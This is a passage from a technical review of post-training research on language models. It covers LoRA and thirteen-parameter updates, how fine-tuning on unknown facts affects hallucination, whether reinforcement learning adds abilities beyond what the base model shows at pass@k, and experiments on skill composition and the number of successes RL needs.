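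Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called Recall-Anchored Distillation. Alongside the medical questions, the model processes 10,000 passages in the style of Wikipedia, and the loss becomes

L = L_SFT + 1.5 × L_anchor

L_anchor measures how far the fine-tuned model's next-word probabilities on these passages have moved from the base model's. The method needs no second network, because switching off the LoRA update gives back the base model. The table compares this method with "replay", which trains on the actual next words of the same passages.

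| Llama 3.1 8B | Medical questions | TriviaQA | PopQA (often obscure facts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 58.1% | 65.0% | 19.3% |
| Ordinary SFT | 59.4% | 44.0% | 11.6% |
| SFT with replay | 59.5% | 32.9% | 3.4% |
| SFT with the anchor | 60.1% | 51.6% | 15.2% |

The anchor recovered about a third of the accuracy lost on TriviaQA during fine-tuning. Replay lowered accuracy further, so the anchor's benefit did not come from exposure to general text. For a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, the anchor raised TriviaQA accuracy only from 23.3% to 23.7%, against 33.0% before fine-tuning. Anchoring the model on encyclopaedia passages recovers less accuracy than giving it four worked examples, perhaps because the passages contain few short answers to questions.

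### Thirteen trained parameters

If a model already holds most of what a task requires, a very small change to its weights might be enough. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how small. LoRA cannot go below a few million trained numbers in a model with billions of weights, so they designed a smaller version, TinyLoRA:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

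U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions of the original matrix W. P₁ to P_u are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to v_u, which many layers can share. The update can therefore only recombine directions already present in W.

Training 13 parameters with RL brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and training 120 brought it to 95%. SFT on worked solutions reached 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL.

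Thirteen numbers at this precision take up 26 bytes, the same as 26 letters of plain text. That is too little to hold a method for solving maths problems, so nearly all of the ability must come from the frozen weights. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already contains the knowledge and that training only needs to change its style, perhaps towards longer answers.

How much the 13 numbers added is less certain. Morris and colleagues put the untrained model's accuracy at 76% in their text, but their table of results lists 88.2% for this model and 76.0% for a smaller one. If 88.2% is right, RL gained about 3 points on GSM8K, and SFT with 13 numbers made the model worse. The gains are clearer on harder problems, where they trained on a more difficult set and tested on six benchmarks:

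| Numbers trained with RL | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC 2023 contest | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 30.0% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 54.5% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 57.5% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 62.5% | 55.2% |

Training thirteen numbers gave about two thirds of the average gain from training every weight, and training 196 gave 87%. The first and last rows come from another group's work, so small differences between rows may reflect the testing procedure.

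However, the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had already been through post-training, so some of the ability that RL brought out may have come from that stage. The Qwen models may also have seen similar problems in pre-training. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. All the tests were in mathematics.

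### Why some training needs a larger budget

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, found that small updates can fall well short of full fine-tuning. They trained Llama-2-7B on programming and on mathematics, using both instruction data and continued pre-training. The instruction data was question-answer pairs, 73 million tokens for programming and 103 million for maths, repeated up to 16 times. Continued pre-training used up to 20 billion tokens of plain code or mathematical web pages. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, after searching for the best learning rate for each method. The table gives the best scores on a set of Python problems and on GSM8K.

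| Training data | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, instructions | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Maths, instructions | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| Programming, continued pre-training | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Maths, continued pre-training | 20.3% | 29.3% |

On instruction data, LoRA matched full fine-tuning if its rank was high enough. At rank 16, a more common setting, it scored 35.8% on the Python problems after four passes through the data. In continued pre-training, LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning at every rank, and the gap grew with more data. Full fine-tuning on 4 billion tokens of code did about as well as LoRA on 20 billion.

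LoRA preserved other abilities better than full fine-tuning. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the model averaged 61.7% on three tests of common sense and school science with LoRA and 54.5% with full fine-tuning. In maths, LoRA at rank 256 caused about as much forgetting as full fine-tuning.

Biderman and colleagues then examined how full fine-tuning had changed the weights during continued pre-training on code. They counted the independent directions needed to account for 90% of each change. The number was already 10 to 100 times a typical LoRA rank after 250 million tokens, and it grew with more training. There may still be an update with fewer directions that works as well, but ordinary training does not produce it.

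The size of the update a model needs seems to depend more on how much it has to learn than on whether it is being instruction-tuned or further pre-trained. On code, different LoRA ranks gave clearly different results only after the first billion tokens of continued pre-training. Because instruction data and continued pre-training data also differ greatly in size, these results do not establish that instruction tuning mobilises knowledge with a small update while continued pre-training adds knowledge with a large one.

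Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) supports this reading. It varied LoRA's rank from 1 to 512 on instruction-following and reasoning data and measured the loss. High-rank LoRA followed the same learning curve as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank LoRA also followed this curve at first, then learned more slowly, with the slowdown starting later at higher ranks. The researchers interpret the slowdown as the point where the update reaches its capacity. Most post-training datasets are small enough to fit within LoRA's capacity.

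In RL, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. The proposed explanation is that RL gives the model much less information to store than supervised training does. In supervised training every target token carries information, whereas an RL attempt yields roughly one bit, for whether the answer was right or wrong. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supplies at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 LoRA for an 8-billion-weight Llama has 3 million parameters. Morris and colleagues explain the poor results of SFT with tiny updates in much the same way. A worked solution contains many incidental details, and SFT trains the model to reproduce all of them.

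LoRA and full fine-tuning can reach the same score while changing a model in different ways. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structure. The required budget is still an informative measure of how much a model has to learn from its training data, and by this measure models learn very little in much of their post-training in mathematics.

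### Teaching a model facts it does not know

None of this rules out learning new facts through fine-tuning. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested it directly on a base version of Google's PaLM 2. They took factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?" and asked the model each one 170 times, using ten different prompts with four examples each. For each prompt they took the model's single most probable answer and 16 random samples. This sorted the questions into four categories:

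- Highly known (24%): the most probable answer is correct with every prompt.
- Maybe known (23%): it is correct with some prompts.
- Weakly known (17%): it is never correct, but at least one random sample is.
- Unknown (36%): the model never gives the correct answer.

The next experiment used fine-tuning sets of a fixed size, with different shares of unknown questions, to train models that were then tested on other questions. The models learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. When their accuracy on separate development questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, they had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. The unknown examples had not noticeably lowered accuracy by that point, since leaving them out gave almost the same result.

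With 50 passes the model learned everything, and its accuracy on other questions fell. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a line to results from all their training sets:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of the data that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned)

The fitted line predicts that if half the examples are unknown, learning all of them will lower accuracy by about 4 points. For such a set, measured accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. The line explains 86% of the variation, and a similar line fitted the results for questions about kinds of fact that did not appear in the training set.

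The most drastic case was training on unknown facts alone. Accuracy on highly known test questions fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" prevented the decline in accuracy on the questions the model answered.

Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models get most of their facts from pre-training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use these facts better. Their best evidence that fine-tuning improves the use of facts comes from varying which known facts the model was trained on. Fine-tuning on "maybe known" facts raised accuracy on other such facts to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after fine-tuning on "highly known" ones. The model had learned to produce facts it was unsure of, but its accuracy on test questions about unknown facts never exceeded 3.2%.

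They contrast this with a stronger claim by Zhou and colleagues, who fine-tuned a capable assistant on only 1,000 examples in 2023 and argued that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pre-training and only a style of response afterwards. But "maybe known" examples change more than style. The experiment is limited to one model and short factual questions, and failing 170 times to recall a fact does not prove that the model lacks it. The model might have produced some of the unknown facts if it had seen the passage they came from, as in the tests of encoding by Calderon and colleagues.

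### Separating the task from the facts

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the design on open models from Alibaba and Meta, with 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the first pass or two through the data, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on other highly known facts reached 93%. That accuracy fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed stable when they left out the unknown facts, so those facts caused the fall.

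They also trained only some parts of the network. The table gives accuracies for a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model.

| Parts trained | Unknown facts in the training set | Known facts in the training set | Known facts outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| MLP layers only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All layers | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All layers, no unknown facts | not applicable | 99.9% | 95.8% |

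With only the attention layers trainable, the model learned how to answer but almost no new facts. With the MLP layers trainable, it learned both, but training damaged its old knowledge. In this setting, mobilisation and acquisition can happen in different parts of the network, which agrees with Xu and Chen's theoretical model, where the MLP holds the answers. The separation is incomplete, because training the MLP layers alone also taught the model how to answer.

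The third row also contradicts the claim that adaptation only releases existing knowledge, because the model learned to answer about 95% of questions on 8,000 facts it had never produced before. The test reuses the training questions, so it shows that the model stored the answers but, as with the invented biographies, not whether it could use them in another form.

The model might lose old facts because it runs out of room to store them, or because training on unfamiliar answers teaches it to guess. Gekhman and colleagues favoured the second explanation in 2024. Kaplan and colleagues tested both by training on invented facts about subjects with either realistic names or random codes. Forgetting rose sharply with the number of facts about realistic names, but even a million facts about random codes caused almost none. Since a shortage of room or a habit of guessing should have caused forgetting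 in both cases, they conclude that new facts interfere with old ones that have similar representations. For instance, after learning that the invented city of Bergadena is in Greece, the model makes mistakes about real cities such as Milan.

Interference less easily explains the harm that Gekhman and colleagues saw on quite different kinds of question. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which newly learned answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts, which could explain some of that harm.

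Kaplan and colleagues reduced forgetting by first training the model on known facts for one pass and saving a copy. They then added the unknown facts, with a penalty for moving away from the copy's output probabilities. Accuracy on other known facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned the new facts nearly as well. LoRA and several other ways of restricting changes to the weights reduced forgetting much less, so how well such methods prevent it depends on the task. The penalty also worked on ordinary instruction data, where accuracy on known facts fell by 1.7 points from its peak instead of 7.4.

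Unlike in the medical experiment by Chen and colleagues, the training and test questions here have the same form, so a change of answer format cannot explain these errors. The model may still encode some of the facts it now gets wrong.

### Memorising its own mistakes

In SFT, new information comes from people or from another model. In RL, the model writes its own training text, and *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) shows that it can learn false statements from that text. The usual reward depends only on the final answer. A model asked for the highest mountain might write in its reasoning that Everest is in Arizona, correct itself, and answer "Mount Everest". The answer earns the reward, and the update makes the whole text more probable, including the false statement about Arizona.

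One study trained six open models with about 4 to 30 billion weights on two sets of questions. One set was TriviaQA, and the other was about articles and stories that the models had already read in continued pre-training. The researchers extracted false statements from rewarded attempts and turned each into a multiple-choice question with the false statement as one of the options. They compared how often the model chose that option before and after the update that rewarded the attempt. As a control, they did the same for false statements that the models had made about questions outside the training set.

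| | Stories and articles | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Rise for rewarded false statements | 5.66 points | 4.01 points |
| Rise for the control statements | 0.47 points | −0.13 points |

The rise averaged 4.83 points across both datasets, compared with 0.17 for the controls. It was as large for statements that the model had retracted in the same reasoning as for the others. The effect was stronger on harder questions, probably because the RL algorithm gives a correct attempt more weight when few of the other attempts at that question succeed. The models also became about 7 points less likely to choose "none of the above" when a question offered the false statement but no correct answer.

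A rise of 5 points is modest, but it has many chances to occur, since 25 to 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false statement. Choosing a statement from a list is also easier than producing it unprompted, as the comparisons of recognition and recall showed. Atmakuru and Goyal therefore measured how likely the models were to generate each false statement when asked the corresponding question. This probability rose sharply at the update that rewarded the statement and stayed up, with no comparable rise for the controls.

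The change is an addition to what the weights encode, because a passing error became a lasting tendency, although one could describe it as strengthening what was there, since the model could already generate these statements with some probability. Nobody put this tendency in the training data on purpose. A second pass of training did not reverse the change. A standard penalty for drifting from the starting model, tested on the stories and articles, reduced the rise by only about half a point.

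## Reinforcement learning experiments: stored abilities and new ones

The false statements that Atmakuru and Goyal tracked became more probable because the models had written them in attempts that earned a reward. RL trains a model on its own attempts, so it might only mobilise what the model can already do. Researchers have disputed this since 2025, and much of the dispute concerns how often a model succeeds before RL begins.

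### Counting success over many attempts

Suppose a model solves a problem in a share p of its attempts. The chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, pass@128 is 92.5%. If the chance is one in 100,000, pass@128 is 0.13%. A test with a single attempt per problem would almost certainly record a failure in both cases. To score a model on a set of problems, researchers average pass@k over them.

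Sampling does not change a model's weights, so pass@k at a large k tests which abilities the model already has. If a base model solves a problem about twice in 128 attempts, and the same model solves it nearly every time after RL, training has raised the success rate on a problem the model could already solve. If the base model never succeeds in 128 attempts, there is stronger evidence that RL added something. This evidence is not conclusive, because a model gives every possible text some tiny probability and would produce any solution given enough attempts.

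The ranking of two models can also reverse as k, the number of attempts per problem, grows. For example, a base model might solve each of ten problems 5% of the time, while after RL it solves six of them 80% of the time and the other four never. At k = 1, the RL model would solve 48% of the problems on average and the base model 5%. At k = 128, the base model would solve 99.9% and the RL model 60%.

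Guessing can inflate pass@k. On a question with four options, random guessing reaches 99% at k = 16. Answers in the AIME contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing reaches 12% at k = 128 and 64% at k = 1,024. Researchers therefore read the reasoning behind a sample of correct answers, or use programming problems, where a solution must pass several tests.

### Base models that overtake their RL versions

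*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with RL-trained versions of the same models. The mathematics experiments used Llama 3.1 and several sizes of Qwen2.5, with up to 32 billion weights. With one attempt per problem (k = 1), the RL versions were ahead on every benchmark, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Another RL model was nearly 30 points ahead of its base model with one attempt and still fell behind as k increased. The results were similar for programming and for questions about images, though the starting models in those experiments had already had some post-training.

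Guessing does not seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the hardest school maths problems it had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 of these problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. The base models also received no worked examples in the prompt, although such examples would normally have helped them.

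The base models solved nearly all the problems that the RL models solved. On two contest problems, the base model also gave the RL model's solutions about as much probability as its own most likely ones. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach but does not add new ones. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

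Yue and colleagues tested whether pass@256 fell only because the RL model's answers had become less varied. They made the model sample more randomly until its answers were as varied as the base model's. It improved slightly but stayed behind the base model, so lost variety is at most part of the explanation.

RL also left much of the base model's range unused. On one set of competition problems, models trained with six different RL algorithms had pass@1 scores 42.6 to 43.9 points below the base model's pass@256. If the base model's pass@256 measures what pre-training stored, these algorithms mobilised only part of it.

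Distillation is supervised fine-tuning on solutions written by a stronger model. Unlike the RL-trained models, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 clearly beat its base model at every k. This suggests that RL is limited by its source of data, because distillation supplies solutions that the model would rarely write itself. But these RL runs were small by later standards, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more RL would push a model past its base version.

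### Recalling facts without reasoning

Factual questions are a cleaner test than mathematics because a model cannot work out most birthplaces by reasoning. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion weights to answer factual questions without writing any reasoning first. An answer earned a reward of 1 if a larger model judged it correct and 0 otherwise. They removed every test question that asked for a fact covered by the training questions. The table shows the accuracy of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model.

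| Training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None on these questions | 63.5% | 30.2% | 23.5% | 5.4% |
| SFT on the correct answers | 62.4% | 29.5% | 29.5% | 5.4% |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | 65.2% | 36.7% | 27.8% | 5.5% |
| RL | 69.9% | 46.4% | 31.4% | 4.7% |

RL raised accuracy by about 27% in relative terms, averaged over the three models and all four question sets. Without SimpleQA, a set of deliberately difficult questions, the average gain would be 36%. SFT also showed the model what a good answer looks like but helped much less on most of the sets, so learning the expected format can't account for most of RL's gain.

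Yang and colleagues then took the test questions that a model had answered wrongly when it always chose the most probable next word. Before RL, they had sampled 128 answers to each question and counted the correct ones. The count predicted well which questions the model would get right after RL:

| Correct answers in 128 samples before RL | Share answered correctly after RL (Natural Questions) |
|---|---|
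| 0 | 6 to 13% |
| 9 to 16 | about 52% |
| 65 or more | about 84% |

The last row is not empty because choosing the most likely word at each step can miss an answer that most samples contain, for instance when the correct answer can be worded in several ways.

In most cases, then, RL moved a correct answer from a low position in the model's output to the top. After RL, one or two attempts did as well as 16 or 32 had before, and the gap between the two models narrowed greatly by k = 256. The top row is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had stored these facts but almost never produced them. This is possible, since an answer with a probability of 1% would be absent from all 128 samples more than a quarter of the time. Some of the corrected answers could also be better guesses based on related facts.

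Separate models were trained on equally large subsets of the training questions to find out which ones mattered. Questions with no correct answer in 128 samples made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone gave 83% of the full gain. Questions with 3 to 64 correct samples gave 70%, and those with 65 or more gave 31%. These shares add up to 184%, so they can't be separate contributions to the gain. It seems that training on any of the subsets improves much the same general ability to recall, and that training on the hardest questions improves it most. The model can learn from the hardest questions because it tries each one repeatedly during training, and an occasional correct answer becomes more probable once it is rewarded.

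On SimpleQA, where the models began at 4 to 5%, no method produced a meaningful gain. RL had very few correct answers to reward, and the models may never have stored most of the facts. Either could explain the result, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

### Choosing among words the model already considered

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, examined how RL changes a model's choice of individual tokens. They had three base models solve 500 maths problems and checked, at every token, whether an RL version of the same model would have chosen a different one. One base model had two RL versions, which made four comparisons. The choices differed at 1 to 4% of positions, mostly where the base model was uncertain how to continue. When they differed, the RL version's choice was usually about the base model's second most probable token, and it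 fell outside the top five at only 0.01 to 0.12% of all positions.

When Akgül and colleagues used the RL model's choice of token wherever the two models disagreed, the base model's accuracy rose to exactly that of the RL model. They offer this as evidence that these few choices cause the gain, but the result follows almost automatically, because the resulting text is what the RL model would have written. The informative findings are that few tokens need to change and that random substitutions did not help.

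Finding each correct word among the base model's leading candidates does not show that RL only selects among reasoning paths the model already has. Suppose a solution depends on 20 uncertain choices and the base model makes each correctly 30% of the time. The chance of making all 20 correctly is about 3 in 100 billion, so sampling any practical number of answers would almost certainly miss the solution. A model that makes these choices reliably can do something that its base version effectively could not.

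Akgül and colleagues' better evidence comes from a training method that leaves out most of RL. They sampled 20 attempts at each of 50 problems that the base model sometimes solved, then trained a small LoRA update, only at the positions where the model was uncertain, to favour words from correct attempts over words from wrong ones. For Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, average accuracy on six maths tests rose from 35.1% to 47.2%, while two models trained with full RL reached 41.0% and 48.5%. Akgül and colleagues put the cost at about $5, against estimates of $600 and $6,300 for the RL models. The method still learns from which attempts succeeded, so one could describe it as a single short round of RL. Its success with so little data fits Morris and colleagues' finding that training 13 numbers can recover much of RL's gain in mathematics.

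### Learning to combine skills

The strongest evidence that RL adds abilities comes from tasks in which researchers control what the model learned beforehand. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used functions that transform a string of characters. They first trained a language model by next-word prediction until it could give the output of individual functions, such as f and g. They then used RL to train it on problems that required applying two functions in a row, such as g(f(x)).

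The model learned to solve combinations of functions that it had not seen. Its accuracy on longer chains also rose from near zero to about 30% with three functions and 15% with four, although RL had trained it only on chains of two. The skill carried over to a different task as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-word training on the same data had none of these effects. When RL trained the model only on single functions, it became very good at those but still could not combine them.

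In a blog post about the work, Yuan and colleagues argue that the claim that RL merely reorders a model's existing answers holds only for tasks where the base model already has a reasonable pass@k and so has little left to learn. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) support this argument with a small transformer pre-trained on chains of simple symbol replacements, a dataset they knew completely. After RL, the model solved new problems that the pre-trained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Training on the model's own correct attempts helped early on, but the gains then levelled off. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that RL on a number puzzle carried over to puzzles with more numbers and to solutions with new structures.

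In several other studies, RL on separate skills did little to help models combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that RL had trained on separate maths skills often scored above 69% on each, but nearly always failed problems that needed two together. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), models updated lists and other data structures. RL on single insertions and deletions barely helped with sequences of them, while RL on sequences improved both. Yuan and colleagues' model also failed to combine functions when RL had used only single ones. Models seem to need practice at combining skills, which RL can provide.

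*Select and Improve* (2026) conflicts more directly with Yuan and colleagues' findings. It used arithmetic problems with several parts, each needing the result of the one before. RL on problems with three to five parts worked if earlier SFT had included some two-part problems. Without those, RL brought no improvement, although the model could solve each part separately. One likely reason is that a model that has never chained two steps will almost never complete three to five correctly by luck, so its attempts earn almost no reward. Yuan and colleagues' two-function problems were easier to solve by luck.

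Combining known steps also differs from inventing a new kind of solution. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models trained with RL to write simulation programs could combine skills they had learned separately, but their performance stayed near zero on problems that needed a qualitatively different approach.

### A controlled test of all three phases

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tried to reconcile the two sides by controlling all of a model's training data. A program generates a network of quantities that depend on one another, then describes it as a word problem about, for example, animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty, and the setting can change while the arithmetic stays the same. A solution counts as correct only if every step and the final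 answer are right, so lucky guesses do not raise pass@k.

Zhang and colleagues trained models with 100 million weights from scratch on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, then used RL to train them on 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges. The table shows how the effect of RL depended on what pre-training had covered.

| Operations in the test problem | Before RL | After RL |
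|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10, as in pre-training | solved almost always within 128 attempts | higher pass@1, no gain in pass@128 |
| 11 to 14 | solved sometimes | higher pass@128 if RL used problems of this length |
| 15 to 20 | almost never solved | higher pass@128 if RL used problems with 11 to 14 operations |

Gains in pass@128 reached 42% when RL used problems with 11 to 14 operations, a range Zhang and colleagues call the model's "edge of competence". Much easier or much harder problems worked less well. Zhang and colleagues argue that Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming that pre-training had covered well, while Yuan and colleagues tested tasks it had barely covered.

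This explains much of the disagreement, though perhaps not all of it. Pass@128 on familiar problems did not improve partly because it was already close to its maximum. But this ceiling effect cannot explain why pass@k fell below the base model's, as Yue and colleagues observed.

#### How much a model must have seen beforehand

In pre-training for the next experiment, models learned problems with 2 to 20 operations in one setting, A. From a second setting, B, they saw only the simplest problems, with two operations, in varying amounts. RL then used both settings equally, at all levels of difficulty.

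When B was absent from pre-training or made up only 0.1% of it, RL did not transfer the skill to B. At 1%, the transfer worked even on problems with 20 operations. The model therefore needed to learn the basic steps in B during pre-training before RL could help it build longer solutions from them. On the simpler problems in B, the solutions mostly followed patterns from A. On harder problems, more solutions had new structures, especially when pre-training had included enough of B.

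The threshold may not apply to larger models. One per cent of 10 billion tokens is 100 million tokens of very simple problems, and 0.1% is 10 million. If the model needs a fixed number of examples rather than a fixed percentage, a much smaller percentage could be enough in a larger corpus.

#### Dividing a budget between mid-training and RL

Zhang and colleagues also compared five ways of dividing a fixed amount of computation after pre-training: mid-training alone, RL alone and three mixtures of the two. Mid-training used next-word prediction, and both methods used problems with 11 to 14 operations.

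On problems with 11 to 14 operations, mid-training with a little RL gave the best pass@1. On those with 15 to 20, a shorter period of mid-training with most of the budget spent on RL worked better. Mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on these harder problems.

In the last experiment, rewarding correct intermediate steps as well as the final answer raised pass@1 on the harder problems by 4 to 5% and reduced the number of correct answers that the model reached by invalid reasoning. The best reward, like the best use of the budget, could differ for real text, where a program can rarely check each step.

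### Parts of a solution and whole solutions

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes two measurements to take before RL. One asks whether the model ever produces a complete correct solution within a realistic number of attempts. The other asks whether it can carry out each step when the prompt tells it which step to do. They give three cases:

- In amplification, the model has both. RL makes existing solutions more frequent, so pass@1 rises much more than pass@k at large k.
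- In the composition-limited case, the model can do every step but rarely puts them together. RL can help if some complete solutions turn up, and otherwise the model needs examples of combined steps.
- In the acquisition-limited case, the model lacks at least one of the steps. It needs supervised training or mid-training first.

Qu tested the scheme with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then into 12134. The problems chained two to four operations. Qu gave three small models different supervised training, then the same RL, and repeated each RL run three times. The table shows pass@1 before and after RL.

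| Supervised training before RL | Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving digits only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, and 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| Both, and 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

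In the second row, every model could perform both operations perfectly, but RL helped only Gemma. This was because, according to its training logs, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before RL, although it had solved none of the test problems. Adding a hundred combined examples was enough for RL to work in all three models. It also let RL raise Qwen3's pass@64 from 18.0% to 48.2%, so RL did more than make already frequent solutions more frequent.

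Measuring complete solutions worked well in these tests, better than measuring separate steps. Models trained on moving digits and 300 combined examples could not add three when Qu asked for that step alone. Yet they used it correctly inside some complete solutions, and RL raised their pass@1 from below 1% to between 17% and 40%. Qu concedes that the experiments do not show that testing the steps separately adds any predictive power. For now, "composition-limited" and "acquisition-limited" are useful descriptions, but the boundary between the two cases is hard to measure.

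### How many successes RL needs

A few successes were enough for Gemma. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, used a text game to measure how many a run requires. The player must open a locked chest with a key or a hammer. The key usually works, but occasionally fails by chance. Sometimes the lock has changed and only the hammer works, so after two failures with the key the best move is to switch. The researchers trained small models from scratch on 9 million games and controlled how often those games showed a player switching in time.

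The RL algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same problem. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If one of four attempts succeeds, its advantage is +0.75 and the others' are −0.25. If all four fail or all four succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

When the pre-training games showed the switch in 1 of 23 relevant decisions, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it. When they showed it in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs did. In those runs RL made the switch even rarer, because it kept rewarding the key. Results between these extremes were nearly all or nothing. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine kinds of obstacle, 53 learned it for all nine, and the other 19 learned it for some.

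Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that they could predict which runs succeed by calculating, before RL starts, the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins. If each attempt switches and wins with probability q, a group of N attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N, which is pass@N. Multiplying this by the number of groups gives the expected count. Runs with about 10 expected successful groups had a 10% chance of learning the switch, rising to 50% at 35 groups and 90% at 80.

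Suppose each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success (q) on every problem, and a run makes 102,400 attempts in groups of 16. Each of the 6,400 groups has a 0.16% chance of containing a success, so the run can expect about 10 successful groups and will probably fail. With four times as many attempts, it can expect about 41 and has slightly better than even odds of succeeding. In the experiments at the level of 1 in 232, where runs had seemed hopeless, 15 of 20 learned the switch when given four to eight times as many attempts, almost exactly the predicted number.

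So when RL fails to teach a skill, the run may just have been too short. The threshold of 35 is specific to this game and training recipe, and lowering the learning rate doubled or tripled it. The models had at most 85 million weights, and the researchers have not yet been able to test the rule on a large pretrained model.

The rule does help explain the results for larger models. Yang and colleagues could train on questions with no correct answer in 128 samples because repeated attempts found some correct answers. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), accuracy on chains of four string functions stayed below 3% with RL alone, even with a budget of 80 million tokens. A supervised warm-up on combined functions raised accuracy to about 40% or 48%, depending on the functions, and RL then raised these figures to about 50% and 61% on half that budget.

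Models also learn nothing from problems that are too easy, as Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) found with ordinary maths problems in *Composition-RL*. During RL on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, the share of training problems that it solved in every attempt rose to about 75%, and it stopped learning from those problems. Xu and colleagues made new problems by joining two, so that the answer to one supplied a number in the other. With the same number of training problems, RL on the joined problems gave an average accuracy of 30.3% on six tests, against 28.1% for RL on the originals. Gradually adding longer chains raised the average to 36.4%. For a model with 30 billion weights, joined problems raised it from 29.2% to 40.7%.

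### A division of labour that depends on the base model

On the common account, RL only mobilises abilities that the model acquired in pre-training. The evidence supports this for facts and for familiar kinds of problem. It supports it less well where the base model can carry out the individual steps but almost never completes a solution, because RL can turn those steps into an ability that no practical number of attempts by the base model would have revealed.

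Facts and skills may differ in RL because a reward doesn't show the model the correct answer. A model that has not stored someone's birthplace can learn it from RL only after naming the right town by chance. A model that can do two steps separately is more likely to put them in the right order, and one such success can help with many other problems. Distillation and mid-training don't have this limit because they show the model solutions it would not have produced.

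The experiments are also more direct evidence against independence than those on fine-tuning. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the same RL on the same problems failed when 0.1% of the pre-training text came from setting B and succeeded when 1% did. A developer who compared the two base models by their average pre-training loss might barely notice the difference. The choice of RL problems also depends on the base model, because the best problems are those it can sometimes solve. Qu cites work in which checkpoints that scored higher after SFT ended up weaker after identical RL, so even the score just before RL can be a poor predictor of the final result.

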